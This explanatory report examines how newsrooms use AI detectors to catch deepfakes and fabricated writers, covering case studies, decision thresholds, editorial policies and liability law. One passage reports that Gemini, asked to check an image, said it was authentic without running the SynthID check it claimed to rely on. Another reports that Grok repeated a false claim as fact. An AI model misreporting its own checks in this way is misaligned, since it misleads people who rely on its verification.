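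The French project Climate Safeguards scans 35,000 two-minute segments of French television and radio a week for climate misinformation. It checks programmes after they have aired, and people verify every detection. In JournalismAI's *Science Feedback*, the project's leader says that detections rose from about 100 a month to 400 when climate debates intensified in summer 2025, which the team had not anticipated. A live desk would face such surges within minutes. The team also found that a model that performed very well on social media didn't work for television and radio, because people speak differently and the transcripts are worse. A newsroom should therefore test a claim detector on its own programmes before relying on it.

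### Live video and remote guests

A synthetic-media detector can score a live feed or a caller within seconds, but a fast score is not necessarily accurate. Ten seconds of video at 25 frames a second contain 250 frames, but nearly all of them show the same face, in the same light, over the same connection, so whatever misleads the detector about one frame will probably mislead it about the others. Live feeds are also compressed, and compression makes detectors less accurate on recorded clips. Published tests on live interviews are scarce, so producers have little evidence beyond the results for recorded clips.

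Checking an interview repeatedly makes a false flag more likely. If software tests a ten-minute interview every ten seconds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine stretches, a genuine guest has a 45% chance of triggering at least one flag, assuming errors are independent. The newsroom could require three flags in a row before alerting the producer. This would remove most isolated errors, but a bad connection can last for the whole interview and cause many flags in a row.

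Full Fact's *What's the harm?*, a study of 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation, describes audio-only fakes as especially hard to verify with certainty. Watermarks provided the strongest evidence of origin, but the researchers found them in only 36 cases. A radio producer with an unknown caller can expect even less evidence, because a phone line carries a narrow range of sound and there is no picture to examine.

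A producer also can't establish from a correct score alone that a guest or stream is authentic. A human impostor with an ordinary webcam would pass a test for AI, as would last year's flood footage in a stream labelled "live". Conversely, a detector might flag a genuine guest whose video software blurs the background or smooths the skin.

Experts can examine a doubtful video more thoroughly, but rarely while a programme is on air. When AFP journalists wanted to check a video of a supposed explosion at the port of Haifa in Israel in March 2026, they sent it, through WITNESS, to a university laboratory in Brazil (Pesquisa FAPESP, *IA contra fake news*, 2026). Expert analysis isn't always decisive. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS said at a webinar that trusted tools had often produced false positives and that forensic experts had contradicted one another (Chandra, *Israel-Iran-US Conflict*, 2026).

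The best time to verify a guest's identity is before the interview. A producer can ring the guest back through the switchboard of the organisation they claim to represent, then send the video link to an address that the organisation confirms. For a live stream from the scene of an event, the producer can ask the person filming to turn the camera towards a particular building and compare the view with street-level pictures. The person can't do this if the stream is an old recording. These checks take minutes and establish who or where someone is, which a detector can't do.

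### What a producer can do with a doubtful result

How to respond to a flag depends on the chance that the guest is fake and on the harm each mistake would cause. Let *q* be the probability that the guest is fake, *F* the harm from broadcasting a fake and *G* the harm from dropping a genuine guest. Dropping the guest causes less harm on average when

*q* > *G* / (*F* + *G*).

If broadcasting a fake would be 20 times as harmful as losing a genuine interview, the producer should drop any guest whose chance of being fake is above about 5%.

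Whether a flagged guest crosses that line depends partly on how likely the guest was to be fake before the flag. The invented detector from earlier flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine material. If one in 1,000 guests booked through a known press office is fake, a flag raises the chance to only about 2%. If one in 20 unknown eyewitnesses who contact the newsroom is fake, it raises the chance to 49%. With these figures, if no further check is possible, the producer should drop the eyewitness but not the guest from the press office.

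The producer can usually delay the item, which does much less harm than dropping it. If the interview has not started, the presenter can take another story while a colleague calls the guest back. The producer can also record the interview and broadcast it later. A transmission delay of a few seconds helps less, because it gives the producer time to cut a swear word but not to find out who is speaking.

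Attribution is useful when the doubt is about what someone says. A presenter can introduce "a man who says he was on the bridge" and say that the programme hasn't confirmed his account. Attribution works less well for a picture that may be fake, because viewers still see it, and others can copy the clip without the presenter's warning.

Once a suspect guest is on air, the producer may have to cut away. This limits the harm from a fake but publicly humiliates a genuine guest, especially if the presenter mentions a deepfake. The presenter should say only what the programme team knows, for example that they need to confirm some details and hope to return to the interview. Careless suspicion can also help people dismiss real events. Chandra quotes Jency Jacob, managing editor of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, on three videos that Israel's prime minister released to prove he was alive. Forensic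 checks found all three genuine, but Jacob says the public believed none of them.

If the guest is real but a claim is doubtful, the interviewer can ask for its source. A flag that is too unreliable to put on screen can still prompt that question, and a guest with a good source loses nothing by answering.

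## Cases in which flags helped, failed or were missing

When newsrooms publish a fake, other journalists often reconstruct what happened. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare the software's results with what a phone call or search would have shown.

### Two photographs of Mitch McConnell

Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky entered the hospital on June 14, 2026, and then largely disappeared from public view. On July 7, an X user posted a picture that appeared to show him on life support, and it spread quickly on X and Reddit. The next day, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture and reported that AI had generated it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026).

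Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, describes separate checks by Lead Stories, another fact-checking site. OpenAI's verification tool found the watermark and identified the picture as made with OpenAI's software. Payne also noticed tubes that merged into one another, and he searched two news sites but found no credible report that McConnell was on life support. The watermark was much stronger evidence than the searches. The searches gave an editor good reason to hold the picture back, but they couldn't prove it fake, because a genuine leaked photograph might also reach X before any newsroom reported it.

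The fact-checkers were lucky with the timing, because OpenAI had joined the SynthID programme only in May, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The same picture made in April might have carried no watermark. The fact-checkers also needed the right tool. In a small test by eWeek's reporter, Gemini missed a picture made with ChatGPT, while OpenAI's tool missed Gemini's pictures and even a screenshot of a ChatGPT picture.

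A chatbot asked to run the check may also give inconsistent answers or skip the check. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about the same White House picture of a crying woman. Gemini first answered that SynthID had detected AI, then, without running SynthID, that the photograph was authentic, and finally that Google's AI had not made it.

On July 12, Senator Mitch McConnell's office released a genuine photograph of him in a rehabilitation centre with his wife, Elaine Chao. He revealed in a statement the same day that he had gone into hospital after a fall (Associated Press, *GOP Sen. Mitch McConnell ends frenzied speculation about his health*, 2026). News outlets published the photograph, but social media users, including the activist Laura Loomer, soon questioned it. Some thought AI had generated parts of it, and others thought it dated from his hospital stay in 2023. Grok repeated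 the claim that it was from 2023 as fact.

PolitiFact rated both claims false the next day. McCullough (2026) reports in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* that Google's and OpenAI's tools found no sign that their companies' own generators had made the picture. Two forensic experts, Matthew Stamm and Hany Farid, found no evidence of AI either. But as Schellmann and Kshirsagar point out, none of the tools could prove the picture genuine. Suppose an editor thinks a picture is equally likely to be real or fake, and the watermark tools can recognise half of all fakes. If they find nothing, the chance that it is fake falls only from 50% to 33%.

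The photograph's content was more informative. McConnell was holding a newspaper that matched that day's Washington Post sports section, so the picture could not have come from 2023 unless someone had altered it. For *Mitch McConnell Photo Released In July 2026 Has NOT Been Publicly Available* (2026), Payne ran a reverse image search and found no copy from 2023. Stamm also advised looking for other photographs, but McConnell's office was the only source.

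Doubters pointed to the newspaper's blurry print, which Stamm called a normal effect of distance, viewing angle and compression. A fake close-up then circulated in which AI had turned the blur into sharp nonsense text. Thompson (2026) explains in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear* that zooming in on the original only makes the blurry text larger. Payne had listed a blurry hand among the signs that the life-support picture was fake. Because blur appeared in both pictures, it was poor evidence that either was fake.

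### Genuine pictures that detectors flagged

No one has reported that the tools gave a false alarm about the McConnell photograph, but detectors have mistaken other genuine news pictures for AI-generated ones. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five commercial tools for NewsGuard on 15 genuine images of the Iran war, mostly from major news organisations. Ten of the 75 verdicts were wrong. The team also used AI to make a light and a heavy edit of each image. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike. The table shows how many of each kind the tools labelled as AI-generated.

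| Tool | Genuine | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

NewsGuard gives two conflicting figures for Hive's performance on heavy edits. The two tools with no false positives were also the worst at catching heavy edits, so an editor could not choose a tool on false positives alone. The test included only 15 genuine pictures, and a tool that wrongly flags 10% of news pictures would still flag none of them about one time in five.

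ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all cause false flags, and that pictures from war zones often have several of these. A picture desk may therefore get more false flags during a war, when it also receives more fakes.

Hive correctly classified every genuine image in the test but misclassified an important video. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had posted a clip of himself drinking coffee in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian strike had killed or maimed him. Hive gave the clip a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and social media users spread the result as proof that he was dead. Someone had apparently applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background.

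Hive may have detected a real trace of editing, but it had no bearing on whether Netanyahu had been in the café. Other pictures and videos of the same café confirmed the clip was authentic. NewsGuard names no newsroom that acted on Hive's score. An editor who trusted the score would have dropped genuine evidence that a prime minister was alive, or reported it as a fake.

### Pictures of Nicolás Maduro

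A warning from a tool led to a better result in January 2026, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A picture that appeared to show him in custody went viral, and the mayor of Coral Gables, Florida, was among those who shared it. CBS News ran it through Google's SynthID tool, which indicated that someone had probably made or edited it with Google's AI. CBS News reported the picture as a likely fake in *Altered and misleading images proliferate on social media after Maduro's capture*.

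That was the right decision if, as seems likely, this was the widely shared picture of Maduro between two US Drug Enforcement Administration agents. Full Fact traced that picture to an X account whose user claimed to have made it with AI. Hany Farid also told Full Fact that significant editing can damage or remove a SynthID watermark, so a newsroom should look for the least edited copy before running the check.

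Ordinary reporting would have raised the same doubt. CBS found a video, generated from the picture, of Maduro leaving an aircraft. The video appeared online about 12 hours before CBS reported that a person in shackles had left the plane carrying Maduro. Fact-checkers for EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* compared the agents' insignia and the aircraft type with verified reports of the operation.

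The New York Times rejected the DEA picture and another that showed Maduro seated in an aircraft. CounterPunch's *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima* (2026) reports that the newspaper relied on visible details rather than a detector. Maduro wore different clothes in the two pictures, and the aircraft had two rows of windows, unlike any that the newspaper's analysts could identify. Malashenko (2026), in *This 'Official Photo' Of Maduro In U.S. Custody Can NOT Be Traced*, found no official source for the aircraft picture and no matching windows on any vessel or aircraft that had carried him. This seems to be the picture on which CBS's two detectors disagreed. If so, the windows were more useful than the detectors for assessing it.

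Two months later, Taiwanese outlets used a third picture of Maduro, which looked like security-camera footage from his cell. The fact-checking site Colombia Check had already shown in January that it was inauthentic. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, tested the outlets' copies with SynthID and confirmed that they were AI-generated. A watermark check before publication would probably have caught the picture. A reverse image search might also have caught it by leading to Colombia Check's article, which explained what was wrong.

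### The Thai police picture

On May 21, 2026, Tha Luang police station in Thailand posted a picture on Facebook of officers in sequinned dance costumes around a handcuffed suspect. British and American outlets reported that the officers had gone undercover in drag to catch a drug dealer. *Telegraph, Sun and Mirror hoaxed by AI picture of Thai police* (Ponsford, 2026) lists several more that ran the story, including the New York Post, the Express and the Daily Mail. The Daily Star put it on its front page.

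An editor at a news agency in Thailand doubted a police picture that appeared to show an undercover team of middle-aged men in dresses. The disguise seemed unlikely, and Thai police don't normally include civilians in such pictures. The agency asked the police station's superintendent, who said that someone had created the image with AI. The station then posted the original, in which the officers wore T-shirts and trousers. The Sun updated its story with a note that it had used the police picture "in good faith", and the Daily Mail published a new story calling the picture a fake.

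Full Fact's *Image of Thai police officers ‘undercover wearing drag’ is fake* reports that the altered picture contained a SynthID watermark and the original did not, so an automated flag would probably have caught it. Phoning the police station would also have worked, though it might have taken longer and required a Thai speaker. A reverse image search would have been less useful, because the station published the original only afterwards.

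Tracing the viral picture of Thai policemen in dresses to its source would have given editors false confidence, because the source was the police station's own Facebook page. The Star's *Viral image of Thai policemen in dresses is fake, say cops* (2026) reports that AFP traced the picture there, and that the officer who posted it told AFP it was AI-generated. He said he had wanted to make the police seem friendlier, and that the rest of the post, which described an arrest, was accurate. Schellmann and colleagues list deference to powerful sources among the reasons newsroom checks fail. Thai police had also altered a picture before. Dawn's *Thai police apologise for AI-modified flood relief image* reports a border unit's apology for a picture that still had a visible Gemini mark in one corner.

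An automatic scan could have warned editors who suspected nothing. Press Gazette cited this case when it launched its tool for scanning articles before publication.

### False pictures from photo agencies

Editors were even less likely to suspect pictures from Iran that photo agencies sent them. In early March 2026, the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs from its database because it suspected that AI had altered some of them. The Dutch news service RTL Nieuws had already published three. In *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) trace the pictures to the Iranian agency SalamPix. SalamPix supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press, which distributed them to newsrooms through other agencies.

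RTL removed its three pictures after ANP alerted it, and it told readers which ones they were. Der Spiegel, which has a large fact-checking department, admitted using one. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), where Baig and Kietzmann work, found SalamPix pictures in its own coverage, removed them all and added correction notes. Several agencies blocked SalamPix or told clients to stop using its pictures.

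Some of the errors were visible. In a picture of a supposed missile strike in Tehran, the writing on a wall and a car was not in any language. But DW receives an average of 140,000 agency images a day, and German law generally allows it to trust these images. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of genuine images, scanning every agency image would produce about 280 false flags a day, and a 5% rate would produce about 7,000.

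DW could greatly reduce the number by scanning only the pictures it was about to publish. Checking the supplier would prevent more errors, because one check at Abaca could have protected every newsroom that received the pictures. Abaca could have asked SalamPix for the original files and other frames from the same scene. A reverse image search usually finds nothing for a newly generated picture, and an editor might wrongly take that as a sign that the picture is genuine.

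### The invented freelance writer

In May 2025, the technology magazine Wired published a feature about couples who married inside online games. The byline was Margaux Blanchard, a supposed freelance journalist. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that nothing alarmed the editors while they worked on the piece and that Blanchard answered their notes promptly. After publication, she could not give Wired enough information for its payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque.

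A Wired editor who had become suspicious of the article ran it through two AI-text detectors, and both rated it as probably human-written. Wired kept investigating, concluded that AI had fabricated the story and retracted it.

Detectors have improved since then, and a current one might well flag the copy. But the article's main fault was that the people it quoted, including a Chicago wedding officiant called Jessica Hu, apparently didn't exist. A fact-checker who tried to phone her would have discovered the problem before publication, however the text was written. Wired admitted that the article had not gone through a proper fact-check or a final edit by a senior editor, although first-time contributors' work should generally get both.

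Checking Blanchard's identity would also have worked. Wired's payment system in effect did this, but only after the article was published. A magazine that asked new writers for payment details before editing their work would get the same warning earlier, with almost no extra work. Some genuine freelancers have unusual payment arrangements, so editors should respond to the warning by talking to the writer rather than making an accusation, since a false one could have legal consequences.

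In its retraction note, Wired said only that the article did not meet its standards, without mentioning AI or an invented writer. Other publications had little reason to check their own articles by Blanchard until August, when she pitched a story to Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch. The story was about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where investigators trained with human remains. Furedi could find no trace of the town and asked to see the public records requests that Blanchard said she had made. She ignored the question, and he alerted Press Gazette.

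In *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) found that at least six publications had run the freelancer's work. Business Insider removed two essays within two and a half hours of Press Gazette's questions. Index on Censorship, which had warned about AI impersonation, withdrew a magazine article.

Furedi's check worked because a town is easy to look up. Business Insider had published first-person essays about remote work and having a child at 45, which contain little that an editor can verify from a desk. For essays like these, a video call with the writer and proof of identity would be more useful than a search.

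Other editors had turned Blanchard down without telling the public. One asked for samples of her work and received two academic papers with her name pasted over the authors'. Another made up a source to illustrate what the magazine wanted, and Blanchard replied that she would interview that person. The editors described these exchanges only after Press Gazette had exposed her. By then her earlier bylines had helped her look legitimate, and the editor who received the papers thought he might have believed her if he had seen those bylines.

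### What cases can and cannot show

Well-documented cases can show how a mistake happens. Wired's experience proves that two detectors can both miss a fabricated article, and the Thai picture proves that an official source can post an AI fake. One good example is enough to prove either point, but collecting more of them wouldn't show how often newsrooms make these mistakes.

Published fakes attract attention because readers and rivals can see them, but fakes that editors reject usually leave no public trace. Kate Burns of Identifai, which sells detection software, says fact-checkers and picture desks stop many deepfakes before the public sees them. She is probably right, although nobody has counted them.

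Suppose that in one year a group of newsrooms stops 90 fakes, publishes 10 and wrongly drops 50 genuine items. If outsiders learn about eight of the published fakes, three of the stopped ones and none of the dropped items, the public record will contain eight failures and three successes. The newsrooms will seem to fail most of the time, although they stopped 90% of the fakes. Their most common error, dropping genuine items, will be missing from the record.

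Some published fakes also go unnoticed. DW found signs of AI in a SalamPix picture that supposedly showed a protest in November 2022, so false pictures may have been in agency archives for years. In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, an editor who had caught one fake reporter wonders how many AI-written pitches he has already accepted.

The fakes that people discover may be unusually easy to detect. The McConnell life-support picture, the DEA picture, the picture of Maduro's cell and the Thai police picture all seem to have carried a SynthID watermark, but Full Fact found no watermark in most of the AI misinformation it studied. A newsroom that judged watermark tools by the famous cases would overestimate how many fakes the tools can catch.

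Larger collections have the same weakness. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* describes Identifai's collection of 10,000 deepfake incidents, of which news media distributed fewer than 1%. The company counted incidents that English-language media had reported or that appeared on social platforms. That percentage does not show what share of news pictures are fake, and the collection omits any fake that nobody recognised.

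None of the cases here involves a newsroom that dropped a true story because of a false flag. This is very weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because they seldom come to light. A newsroom could find some of them by listing the items it drops after a flag and checking a month later whether another outlet has confirmed any.

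## Who decides and who answers for mistakes

News organisations agree in their rules that journalists are responsible for what they publish, whatever software they used. The rules are much vaguer about automated flags. A duty editor who wants to run a clip despite a detector's warning may find no rule on who can override it or what to write down afterwards.

### What newsroom rules require

In *Standards around generative AI* (2023), Barrett told AP staff to treat anything from a generative tool as "unvetted source material", which would include a chatbot's opinion that a video is real. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), AP's revised 2026 guidelines still don't let AI replace source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and they require a journalist to review all AI output.

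AP's 2023 standards also told journalists not to use material if they had "any doubt at all" about its authenticity. Any journalist can therefore hold back a flagged clip, but overriding the flag requires removing the doubt first. A genuine clip that is wrongly flagged stays unpublished until someone finds good evidence for it. The New York Times could hardly have printed the president's photograph of Maduro under AP's rule. AP has more reason to be strict, since a fake that it distributes can appear in hundreds of other outlets.

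Reuters' rules, unlike AP's, cover items that no journalist looks at before publication. Roush (2023) published a memo from the agency's editor-in-chief and its ethics editor in *What Reuters is telling its journalists about using artificial intelligence*. Reuters was then publishing more than 1,000 pieces of economic data a month without human intervention. For fully automatic stories, the memo made journalists responsible for deciding that the technology was good enough. The same principle suits a detector that scans every picture, because no editor reviews the scores of the pictures it passes. Someone therefore has to answer for the decision to rely on the scan.

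Reuters also planned to have journalists log their use of AI in a shared channel, which an editor would eventually monitor. In the more recent *The tools that keep Reuters journalists and its customers ahead*, Thomson Reuters says journalists edit, verify and are accountable for the result.

In *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026) compared public documents from the BBC, Reuters and the Guardian and found that the BBC requires human review and clear labels for AI content. BBC guidance also makes a senior editorial figure responsible for overseeing how staff use an AI tool.

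Outside bodies judge the broadcast rather than the software. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, requires news to be duly accurate and expects broadcasters to correct significant mistakes quickly on air. A broadcaster that airs a fake can therefore breach Ofcom's code even if its detector found nothing. Ofcom also requires television broadcasters to keep recordings of their output for 60 days, but these would not show which warnings the producer saw.

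Reporters Without Borders and partner organisations launched the Paris Charter in 2023. Thomson Foundation's *Paris Charter on AI and Journalism unveiled* lists its ten principles. Under the charter, AI systems should undergo independent evaluation before journalists use them, and media outlets are always accountable for what they publish. Newsrooms should also make particular people responsible for AI systems and keep the ability to switch the systems off.

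| Rules | Who decides | What they ask people to record |
|---|---|---|
| AP | A journalist, who reviews all AI output | No log of flags in the 2023 standards |
| Reuters | Reporters and editors, who approve anything that relies on AI | Uses of AI, in a shared channel (a 2023 plan) |
| BBC | A human reviewer, with a senior figure overseeing the tool | Labels for the audience |
| Ofcom | The broadcaster | Recordings of what it aired |
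| Paris Charter | People in the newsroom, who can switch a system off | A public list of the AI systems in use |

None of these records would reliably show that an editor saw a flag and overrode it. Reuters' log might, but only if journalists counted running a detector as using AI.

Many other policies focus on AI that produces content. The Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun adopted guidelines in November 2026 that divide uses of AI into support, organisation and generation. The newspaper will tell readers when generation plays a large part in a story, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026). A detector generates nothing that readers see, so this disclosure rule wouldn't apply to it, although a flag can determine whether a story appears at all.

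The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI, 2026) found that newsroom policies tend to state principles without practical guidance. They rarely cover software purchases, even though a tool's algorithms may subtly influence editorial decisions. In late 2024, the Thomson Reuters Foundation surveyed 221 journalists in the Global South, and about 80% said their newsrooms had no policy to consult, though that share has probably fallen since.

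Model policies and professional codes only partly settle who decides and who answers for mistakes. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) makes journalists responsible for everything they publish, including chatbot answers that no one reviews beforehand. The American Society of Professional Journalists is revising its code of ethics, largely because of AI, but Noveck (2026) notes in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* that the society cannot enforce the code. At 967 words, the new draft is also too short to include instructions on overriding a detector.

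A newsroom could fix this with its own short rule that lets any journalist hold a flagged item, allows only the duty editor to release it, and requires a sentence on what the editor relied on.

### When a publisher is liable

A publisher is generally legally responsible for a false story even if software caused the mistake. Reuters told its staff this in the 2023 memo. If a newspaper runs a fake video that appears to show a named shopkeeper setting fire to a rival's shop, the shopkeeper can sue the newspaper for defamation even if a detector didn't flag the clip.

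The detector's result may still matter when a court considers how carefully the newspaper checked the story. In England and Wales, section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Courts have considered what the publisher did to verify a story and whether it asked the person concerned for comment. A clean scan would be some evidence of care, but not much if nobody had rung the shopkeeper.

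In American defamation law, the degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, while a public official or public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that recklessness requires evidence that the publisher actually had serious doubts about the statement's truth. A flag that the editor saw and overrode could help prove such doubts, especially if the editor did no further checking.

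Overriding a flag doesn't by itself prove that an editor was reckless, because most flags may be wrong when fakes are rare. An editor who knew this and had matched the flagged clip with street-level pictures would have good grounds for running it.

Newsroom lawyers may worry that a claimant will obtain the record of an override. This is a better reason to document what the editor checked than to keep no records. A record showing that the editor spoke to the fire service and found a second recording helps the newspaper, while one showing only that someone clicked a button helps the claimant.

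Wrongly calling something fake can also be defamatory. A newspaper that says a named photographer fabricated a picture is accusing them of dishonesty. Blaming a detector offers little protection, since English law generally treats someone who repeats a defamatory allegation as if they had made it. Saying "We could not verify this clip" is much safer, particularly when the uploader is anonymous, because it accuses nobody.

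Editors can reduce the risk of defamation by privately asking the photographer how they made a picture before sending the detector's score to other picture desks. Defamation requires communication to a third person, so the private question doesn't defame the photographer, but sharing the score might.

### The exception in the EU's AI Act

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Disclosure is not required if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

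A newspaper that publishes an AI-written summary of a council meeting doesn't have to label it if an editor has reviewed it. If the summary goes online automatically, having an editor-in-chief is not enough, because the exception to labelling also requires review or editorial control.

The exception covers only text. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake image, recording or video has to disclose it, though the requirements are lighter for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. Article 50(4) also doesn't cover how a newsroom should respond to a flag. Running a detector on a viewer's clip doesn't generate content, and a broadcaster that unknowingly airs someone else's deepfake hasn't used AI to create it, so its mistake falls under defamation law and broadcasting rules.

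Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but not Article 50(4). It also gave makers of existing generators a few more months to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Once they do, watermark detectors should be able to recognise more fakes.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, wants a similar link between review and responsibility. It wants people to check journalism that AI has generated or significantly altered, and a person or organisation to accept editorial responsibility explicitly. It adopted a draft resolution in September 2026, according to Adevărul's *Consiliul Europei cere verificare umană pentru conținutul creat cu AI*. The Assembly's resolutions don't bind governments.

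The AI Act gives publishers a reason to have a person approve AI text, since approval removes the need for a label. But Article 50(4) doesn't specify how closely that person must read the text. An editor who approves forty summaries in ten minutes might meet the formal requirement while checking almost nothing.

### What vendors promise

A newsroom that pays damages because of a detector's mistake will probably recover little from the vendor. Software contracts commonly offer the service "as is" and limit the vendor's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped liability at that amount or $100, whichever was greater. They also made users responsible for checking the accuracy of output before using or sharing it.

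Suppose a newspaper pays $6,000 a year for a detector and loses $300,000 after wrongly accusing a photographer of fakery. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the newspaper could recover at most 2% of its loss. To recover even that, it would have to show that the vendor broke the contract, and one false positive wouldn't normally be enough. The contract may not guarantee the vendor's advertised accuracy.

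Such terms are defensible up to a point. The editor decides whether to use a score to choose which clip to check next or to accuse someone on the front page, and the vendor can't know which it will be. But only the vendor knows how it trained the detector and when it last changed the threshold. A fairer contract would make the vendor answer for that information, for instance by requiring it to publish error rates and warn customers before each update. A large broadcaster may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small news site usually has to accept the standard ones.

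### Responsibility without control

In an April 2026 article, The New York Times attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. The remark was an AI-generated summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. The Times held the reporter formally responsible, writing in its correction that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned" (reproduced in Futurism's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning About AI Use*). That was reasonable, because the reporter could have looked for the original remark.

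It is harder to blame an editor who relied on a detector that someone else chose, with a threshold nobody explained. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of 209 publications, offers a way to analyse such cases. It divides editorial authority into decision rights (who chooses what to publish), epistemic warrant (whose claims to knowledge others accept) and responsibility (who can be held to account). An editor traditionally had all three. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that AI can separate them, leaving journalists accountable for work they have less control over.

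The review describes two shifts in authority. Inside the newsroom, journalists gradually defer to language models, although no policy requires it. Outside it, platforms and vendors gain influence because newsrooms depend on their software. Journalists may also feel less responsible for a decision if they read the model's explanation and believe they have checked it, an effect the review calls a "moral buffer". Managers can make this worse by pointing to the "human in the loop" when the workflow gives that person little chance to intervene.

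Most of this argument concerns AI that writes, and it applies to some flags more than others. According to the review, journalists defer to language models partly because the models imitate the confident style of professional news. A bare score of 0.62 can't imitate that style, and several fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed found such scores puzzling. An AI verdict with three fluent paragraphs of reasons is much more likely to make journalists defer.

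The review also interprets other people's research rather than measuring how much authority has moved. Sorrentino and colleagues suggest that the shift is now typical in newsrooms, partly because more of them use AI for writing and analysis. That doesn't follow, because a newsroom can buy a tool and then ignore it. The review itself calls for detailed empirical studies of how authority changes in different newsrooms.

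Davis and Attard, in *The morass is just getting ... deeper and deeper and deeper*, give a reason to expect large differences between newsrooms. They found that concern about accuracy and public trust had held back the use of generative AI in Australian newsrooms, and they cite a 2025 survey in which 63% of Australian journalists had not used it at work in the previous year. Those journalists almost certainly did not let a chatbot make editorial judgements for them in that period, though some may have worried about losing their own judgement.

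### Four routes of displacement

Software could displace editors' judgement in at least four ways, and the evidence for each is different.

The software can influence which items journalists examine by ranking them. ClaimBuster's daily emails of ranked claims led to a few published fact-checks, but use of the emails fell, which shows that journalists can also ignore a ranked list. Sorrentino and colleagues cite research finding that audience metrics, a similar tool, have changed what newsrooms prioritise. Nobody seems to have counted the false claims that journalists missed because software ranked them low. A newsroom could estimate the number by checking a few low-ranked items each week.

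A vendor, rather than the newsroom, can set a detector's threshold. There is good evidence that vendors make such choices. NVIDIA, for example, made its detector favour false positives. The effect on a news desk could be large. Suppose staff have time to investigate all 67 flags from the invented detector, which flags 18 of 20 fakes and 49 of 980 genuine clips. The vendor then lowers the threshold, so the detector flags 19 fakes and 98 genuine clips. Staff can still investigate only 67 of the 117 flags. If they see no scores and choose at random, they will find about 11 fakes instead of 18.

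No published case shows a threshold change altering what a newsroom ran, but other changes by vendors have caused trouble. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation whose archive supplier moved to a cloud-based system. Staff at first thought, wrongly, that the new system had removed the provenance records from their photographs, and they learned how exposed they were to a supplier's decisions. Newsrooms could avoid some of this exposure by building their own tools, but Davis and Attard note that this takes a lot of resources. A less demanding precaution is to keep a few hundred clips of known origin and run them through the detector after every update.

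Overriding a flag can also take more effort than accepting it, as it does in Press Gazette's publishing system. Without override rates, nobody can tell how the extra effort affects editors. In Beck's experiment, members of the public rejected fewer AI-extracted figures when they had to supply a correction.

Experience in medicine suggests that the extra step may have little effect when warnings are frequent. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been correct, but rates this high also suggest alert fatigue.

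Newsroom hierarchy can have the opposite effect. Schellmann and colleagues point out that fact-checkers are often entry-level or freelance staff whom others can easily overrule. It may be harder for a junior fact-checker to hold a story over a doubtful clip than for a senior editor to release it. A warning that everyone can see might help, because the fact-checker could at least ask for a written reason for overriding it. To avoid favouring either decision, a newsroom could ask editors for a one-sentence explanation whether they follow a flag or override it.

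Finally, journalists may lose skills that they no longer practise. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

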